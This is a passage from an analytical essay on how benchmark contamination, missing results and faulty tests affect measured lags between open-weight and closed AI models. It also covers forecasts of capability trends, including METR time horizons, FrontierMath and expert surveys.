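Several owners of private tests run open-weight models on other companies' servers, as Epoch AI did with DeepSeek-V3.2, and faulty setups there can lower scores. This would lengthen the lag mainly on private tests. To explain the whole four-month difference, though, faulty setups would have to lower scores by 0.5 log-odds, for example from 50% to 38%. A fault that large would be hard to miss, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

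The group that enters more models tends to look further ahead by chance, because the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky. Suppose ten closed models and three open-weight models have the same true ability, and the sampling error of each score is 0.2 log-odds. The highest closed score will on average be 0.14 log-odds above the highest open-weight score, which is a lead of about a month if scores rise by 1.5 log-odds a year. This also happens on public tests, but the effect is larger on small tests, and several of the private ones are small.

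Missing results matter more. Some private benchmarks are rarely run on open-weight models, and METR warns that it may skip certain releases. One reader of the analysis pointed out that METR's latest result for a Chinese model was for Kimi K2, from November 2025. If the first open-weight model to reach a level isn't tested, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long.

On ARC-AGI-2, for example, Kimi K2.5 was about ten months behind at one threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, had no official score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured it at 46% in its own setup, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%, compared with about 69% officially. The analysts left this result out. An official score of about 40% would have put DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind the closed models of November 2025 and eight or nine months behind those of summer 2025.

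The analysts rejected a crossing if a model missing from the data would plausibly have passed the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, made these judgements and wrote nearly all the code. The analysts overruled it in several cases, every time to accept a crossing it had rejected. They published the data and the model's reasons, so others can redo the selection. It would be useful to know how much the two lags change under a stricter or looser rule.

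The public and private benchmarks also differ in who ran the tests. On six of the nine public benchmarks, at least some scores come from developers or outside submitters, under varying settings. On the private ones, the owner usually ran every model. If developers of open-weight models report higher scores than the owners would measure, the measured lag on public benchmarks is too short even without contamination. A fairer comparison would limit the public side to GPQA, MATH and a practice version of the AIME, which Epoch AI ran itself. The private side would include only SimpleBench, METR's time horizons and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks that the analysts run themselves.

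Some of the private tests are also partly exposed. OpenAI has most FrontierMath problems, and providers of closed models receive the semi-private ARC-AGI tasks during grading. Any resulting inflation would make closed models pass thresholds too early, which would make the measured private lag too long. Hosting faults, missing results and exposure all push the measured private lag upwards, so the true difference between private and public lags is probably smaller than four months.

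### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is near the low end of the range for public benchmarks. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it would average a longer lag on private benchmarks with a shorter lag on public ones.

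Comparing individual models in Epoch AI's own table gives a somewhat longer lag. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 points on 20 April 2026, five months after closed models passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. The scores have wide margins of error (the 95% interval for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3), so the two estimates of the lag don't clearly disagree.

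A gap in points also doesn't convert directly into months. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The best closed score rises in jumps, and Gemini 3 Pro alone raised it from 150.0 to 153.5. An open-weight model that falls just short of one jump can therefore be many points behind but only a few months late.

### Tasks from inside the companies

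Developers of the leading models have also begun to publish results on tasks from their own work. These tasks are the hardest to leak, but outsiders can't check them.

| Series | Could a model have trained on the tasks? | Who can check the results |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Unlikely, though providers receive the tasks during testing | Anyone, since METR publishes its run data |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Not on the tasks themselves if they arise after training | OpenAI |
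| Google's research tasks | As for OpenAI | Google |
| Anthropic's capability index | Depends on which tests it includes | Anthropic, and METR during one review |

In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly success rates for its agents on research tasks of different lengths, from January to July. The writer Ramez Naam read the series as flat. In November OpenAI extended the series and changed its method, and Google released similar figures for a single period. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* now finds growth, but far slower growth from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

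Naam uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times out of five. He puts it at about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR measured a horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Naam estimates the horizons of later models with a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the 80% horizon. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times Google's.

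Most of that difference in level could come from whose working time each series uses to measure task length. METR's contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If OpenAI's task lengths are closer to what its own experienced staff would need, the factor of 33 shrinks to between 2 and 7. This wouldn't explain the slower growth, because a constant factor doesn't change the growth rate.

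A changing mix of tasks could hide some of the models' improvement. METR gives every model the same tasks, but a company's researchers choose what to hand over, and they probably hand over harder work as the models improve. If the typical one-hour request becomes harder by 1.0 log-odds a year while the models gain 1.5, the measured gain is only 0.5. In the earlier notation, d rises with time, as it does when LiveBench replaces its easiest questions. OpenAI could separate the models' improvement from the rise in difficulty by giving an older model a sample of recent requests.

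The slow growth may also be real. Automatic checks can grade METR's original tasks, and developers can train models on that kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on work closer to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

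The gap is between two kinds of unpublished task, so leaked questions can't explain it, but training aimed at tasks that a program can check would. Kwa and colleagues had found a milder effect in their 2025 paper, which rated tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as changing surroundings or no way to check an answer midway. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

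Anthropic's index shows progress accelerating, the opposite of the trend in OpenAI's series. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported because it includes unreleased models.

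METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that, in the public record, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't tell whether the index sped up equally on public and unpublished tests.

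## Extrapolating trends to future dates

Extrapolating a benchmark trend depends on its current level and its slope. Constant inflation of public benchmark scores makes the trend line too high, and inflation that grows over time also makes it too steep. These two errors affect forecast dates very differently.

### A lag adds months, a flatter slope multiplies them

Suppose that the best model has a time horizon of 1 hour today, and a forecaster wants to know when models will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The general formula is

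wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

and log₂(160) is 7.3, so the horizon has to double 7.3 times. At the 70 days per doubling that Kwa and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, the wait is about 510 days. At the 143 days they found on METR's mostly unpublished tasks, it is about 1,050 days. Both rates come from models released in 2024 and serve only as illustrations, since the annotators' timing errors could account for the whole difference between them.

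Now suppose that progress on the hidden test is just as fast as on the public one but four months behind. The wait for 160 hours then grows from about 510 days to about 630, and a target of 8 hours or 1,000 hours would also move back by four months. A flatter slope adds more the further away the target is:

| Target horizon | Doublings from 1 hour | Public trend, 70 days a doubling | Same slope, four months behind | Flatter slope, 143 days a doubling |
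|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.0 | 70 days | 190 days | 140 days |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | 210 days | 330 days | 430 days |
| 40 hours | 5.3 | 370 days | 490 days | 760 days |
| 160 hours | 7.3 | 510 days | 630 days | 1,050 days |

For the 2-hour target, the correction for the lag is larger than the correction for the slope. The two are equal after 1.7 doublings, at a horizon of about 3 hours, and the slope correction is larger for any longer target.

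A hidden test can be both behind and flatter. Let w be the wait according to the public trend, ℓ the time the hidden test needs to reach today's public level, and k the public slope divided by the hidden one. Then

corrected wait = ℓ + k·w

In the earlier illustration with inflation growing from zero, ℓ is 0 and k is 2.1/1.5, or 1.4, so a public forecast of two years becomes 2.8 years.

For distant targets, a lag of a few months is small compared with the uncertainty in the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimate a long-run doubling time of 207 days. Over 7.3 doublings, the 95% interval around that estimate gives a range of about 1,220 to 1,760 days, a difference of 18 months.

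The forecast also depends on the period used to fit the trend. From the long-run trend, Kwa and colleagues estimated that models would reach a horizon of 167 working hours around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 puts half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. Both estimates use the same tasks, so the gap between them does not reflect a difference between public and hidden tests. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in the faster trend because it rests on only seven models. They attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which the interval includes.

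Later results allow a rough check. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon was 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Extrapolating from o3 to November gives 16.5 hours with SWE-bench Verified's 70-day doubling time, 5.4 hours with 143 days and 3.9 hours with 207 days. The SWE-bench Verified rate would therefore have overestimated the horizon more than threefold. A forecast using it would have needed a slower rate whether or not leaked questions contributed to the error.

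### Forecasts compared with results

So far, forecasters have underestimated progress on hidden tests more often than they have overestimated it, although slower progress seems a natural forecast because scores on these tests are harder to inflate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict the top future score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the rolling programming test described earlier. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

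The forecast rise from 14% to 33% over four years is 0.28 log-odds a year. Scores on the programming contests discussed earlier mostly rose by about 1.5 log-odds a year. At that rate, a score of 14% at the end of 2026 would reach 98% by the end of 2030. A discount for contamination can't explain such a low forecast, because scores would have to rise more than five times as fast on public benchmarks as on hidden ones.

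GPT-5.2's 33% is less impressive than it looks. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that it was five problems out of 15. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had. With 15 problems, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 33% is about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' 14%.

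The rule for settling the forecast also favours high scores. The institute says the final answer will be at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets, so a single lucky result can raise it. A model that can solve 20% of such problems has a 16% chance of solving at least five in a set of 15. If it took four such sets in a year, it would have about a 50% chance of doing so at least once. The experts' forecast for 2026 was probably too low, though by less than the 19-point difference suggests, and their forecast for 2030 looks much worse.

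In earlier work, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on the public tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test). Excessive caution about AI progress in general would explain both these errors and the one on LiveCodeBench Pro.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* allows a direct comparison. It covers a different survey, in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The organisers updated the starting scores when OpenAI announced o3, so some respondents saw older figures.

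| Test | Access | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly hidden, except from OpenAI | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | Public | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | Public | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.6 |

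The forecast for the hidden test was almost exact, while some of the forecasts for the public tests were too high and others too low. One hidden test isn't enough to show that hidden scores are easier to predict, but nothing in the table supports lowering forecasts for them.

The respondents overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because some of its tasks are faulty. Some respondents had expected rapid gains because many companies tune their models for that test. But OpenAI's later audit implied that a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

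### Epoch AI's projections for FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025 and commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates many benchmark trends. For each test, the researchers take the successive record scores, rescale them so that random guessing counts as zero, and fit an S-shaped curve over time, which is a straight line in log-odds. They projected that FrontierMath could be solved as early as 2027. In a follow-up a month later, Epoch AI projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026.

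The follow-up also estimated how many problems the models of that time could solve. Over GPT-5's 32 runs, each doubling of the number of runs added fewer newly solved problems than the last. Epoch AI then gave the model 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had never solved, and it solved none of them. Including all other recorded runs, by models from several companies, brought the total to 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited runs. It assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which left about 20% that were sound but that the models of October 2025 could not solve.

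The June 2026 audit showed that far more problems were faulty. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, so only 172, or 57%, had been sound. The share solved at least once was also 57%, which is partly a coincidence because models can sometimes match the answer key of a flawed problem. Still, many of the problems that had seemed unsolvable probably had no correct answer.

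Whether the 70% projection came true therefore depends on the version of the benchmark. In June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed GPT-5.4 at 47.6% and within 10% of the leader, almost certainly on the original problems. That puts the leader at no more than about 58%, well short of 70%. On the corrected problems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87%, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites a secondary leaderboard.

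The faults also made the target look further away than it was. *AI in 2030* acknowledges that faulty questions can put a perfect score out of reach, but expects little effect on the fitted curves because most scores were still below any such ceiling. Counting all problems, GPT-5's single-run score of 29% was 1.7 log-odds short of 70%. If all the problems it solved were sound, it had solved about 51% of the sound ones and was only 0.8 short of 70%. Faults can therefore delay a forecast even when scores are well below the ceiling.

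Epoch AI measured GPT-5 Pro at 13% on Tier 4, the hardest tier, in October 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected set, and by that figure the tier was close to solved before 2027.

Epoch AI suggested splitting any later gain into problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, and problems that no model had solved. A score of 87% on the 295 corrected problems means about 257 were solved, at least 90 more than all models combined had solved in October. But Epoch AI had repaired 123 problems in the meantime, so it isn't clear from the totals alone how much of the increase came from new ability and how much from corrected answer keys.

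### Hidden tests and ordinary work

Extrapolating a trend from a benchmark without leaks can still give dates that are too early for ordinary work. If models improve faster at tasks that a program can grade than at work with vague goals and no answer key, a hidden test of gradable tasks will overstate progress on such work.

*AI in 2030* raises this concern about FrontierMath. FrontierMath's answers are mostly numbers, so a model may find some by brute force, without the reasoning that the problem's author intended. RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, has clear feedback and few things happening in parallel, unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines. Kwa and colleagues add that real tasks often involve other people or agents, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability.

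Models' 80% time horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, but double about as fast, every 204 days compared with every 207. At that pace, models reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length 13 to 17 months after they reach 50%. This lag is constant, like the one from leaked questions, but several times longer. Reaching 99% would presumably take longer still, though Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

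There is weaker evidence that the slope itself is flatter on ordinary work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, tests models on multi-week office projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra rated about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means a judge would prefer Astra's work about 63% of the time, a difference of 0.5 log-odds. On the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, the same two models differ by 3.0 log-odds. The two differences are not really equivalent, because one measures preference and the other success, and ARC-AGI scores tend to rise in bursts. But Astra's presentation was also worse than Sol's, which a test of correct answers would not have detected.

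The slow growth in OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks is similarly ambiguous. *AI in 2030* reviews trials of AI tools for software engineers. Most found modest gains of 10 to 20%, but one of the most careful found a 20% slowdown. These trials used tools from 2023 to early 2025, so they show that high benchmark scores didn't bring equally large gains at work, but they provide little evidence about the rate of improvement since then.

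Other evidence suggests that AI progress on ordinary work is keeping pace with progress on benchmarks. Kwa and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, partly because trends were similar on messy and tidy tasks. They could not rule out slower progress across the full range of work needed to automate a software engineer's job. Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was low partly because it started from an outdated figure, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue depends on prices, marketing and the number of customers as well as on how useful the models are, so it is only weak evidence for the benchmark trends.

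Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted on arXiv in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Authors may have become more willing to disclose AI use. Still, the 6% is hard to explain if FrontierMath scores reflected only an ability to solve problems with numerical answers.

Some newer tests try to use questions closer to real work without letting answers leak. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September 2026, consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by or associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems have no published answers to memorise, unless a solution has gone unnoticed in the literature. But grading is still automatic, so the test doesn't measure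 work in which people disagree over what counts as good. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one familiar convenience, such as easy grading.

### Which correction the data support

A forecaster can estimate the lag ℓ and the slowdown factor k from the scores of a series of models on both a public and a hidden test. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the best score rose half as fast on SWE-rebench's fresh tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, so k is 2. A score two years away on the public trend is then about four years away on the fresh tasks, plus the lag.

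This correction is right for predicting a SWE-rebench score but probably too large for predicting ability, because the fresh tasks may vary more in difficulty. If that fully explains the transfer slope of 0.54 between the two tests, k falls to about 1.1, and two years become 2.2. The fresh slope is also very uncertain, so a sensible forecast would cover values of k from 1.1 to 2.

When only a hidden series exists, the forecaster should extend it without subtracting anything for contamination, because hiding the questions already prevents most of it. It is more important to fit a realistic ceiling, to use anchor models if the questions change, and to avoid fitting the trend to a burst of fast progress. The best ARC-AGI-2 score rose in such a burst up to February 2026, and extending that pace would have predicted about 99% by July, when the actual score was 90.4%. If the forecast is about reliable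 work and the series measures 50% success, the forecaster should add the reliability lag of 13 to 17 months.

The inflation estimates in earlier sections justify moving a forecast based only on public scores about three to seven months later. Most of the estimates are near the low end, and the larger ones come from altered programming tasks that may also have been harder than the originals. Epoch AI argues that overfitting matters less for forecasts over several years, because developers also overfitted to past benchmarks, and solving those benchmarks still coincided with real gains in ability. This holds if inflation levels off, but if it keeps growing, the error increases the further ahead the forecast extends.

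A forecaster can't tell from public scores which of these is happening, so they should keep the public slope for the central estimate and use a flatter one for the late estimate. For a target 24 months away on the public trend, a four-month lag gives a central estimate of 28 months. With k at 1.4, as in the earlier illustration, the late estimate is about 38 months. Neither figure is worth calculating once the public score is near its ceiling, as it was on SWE-bench Verified by the summer of 2026.
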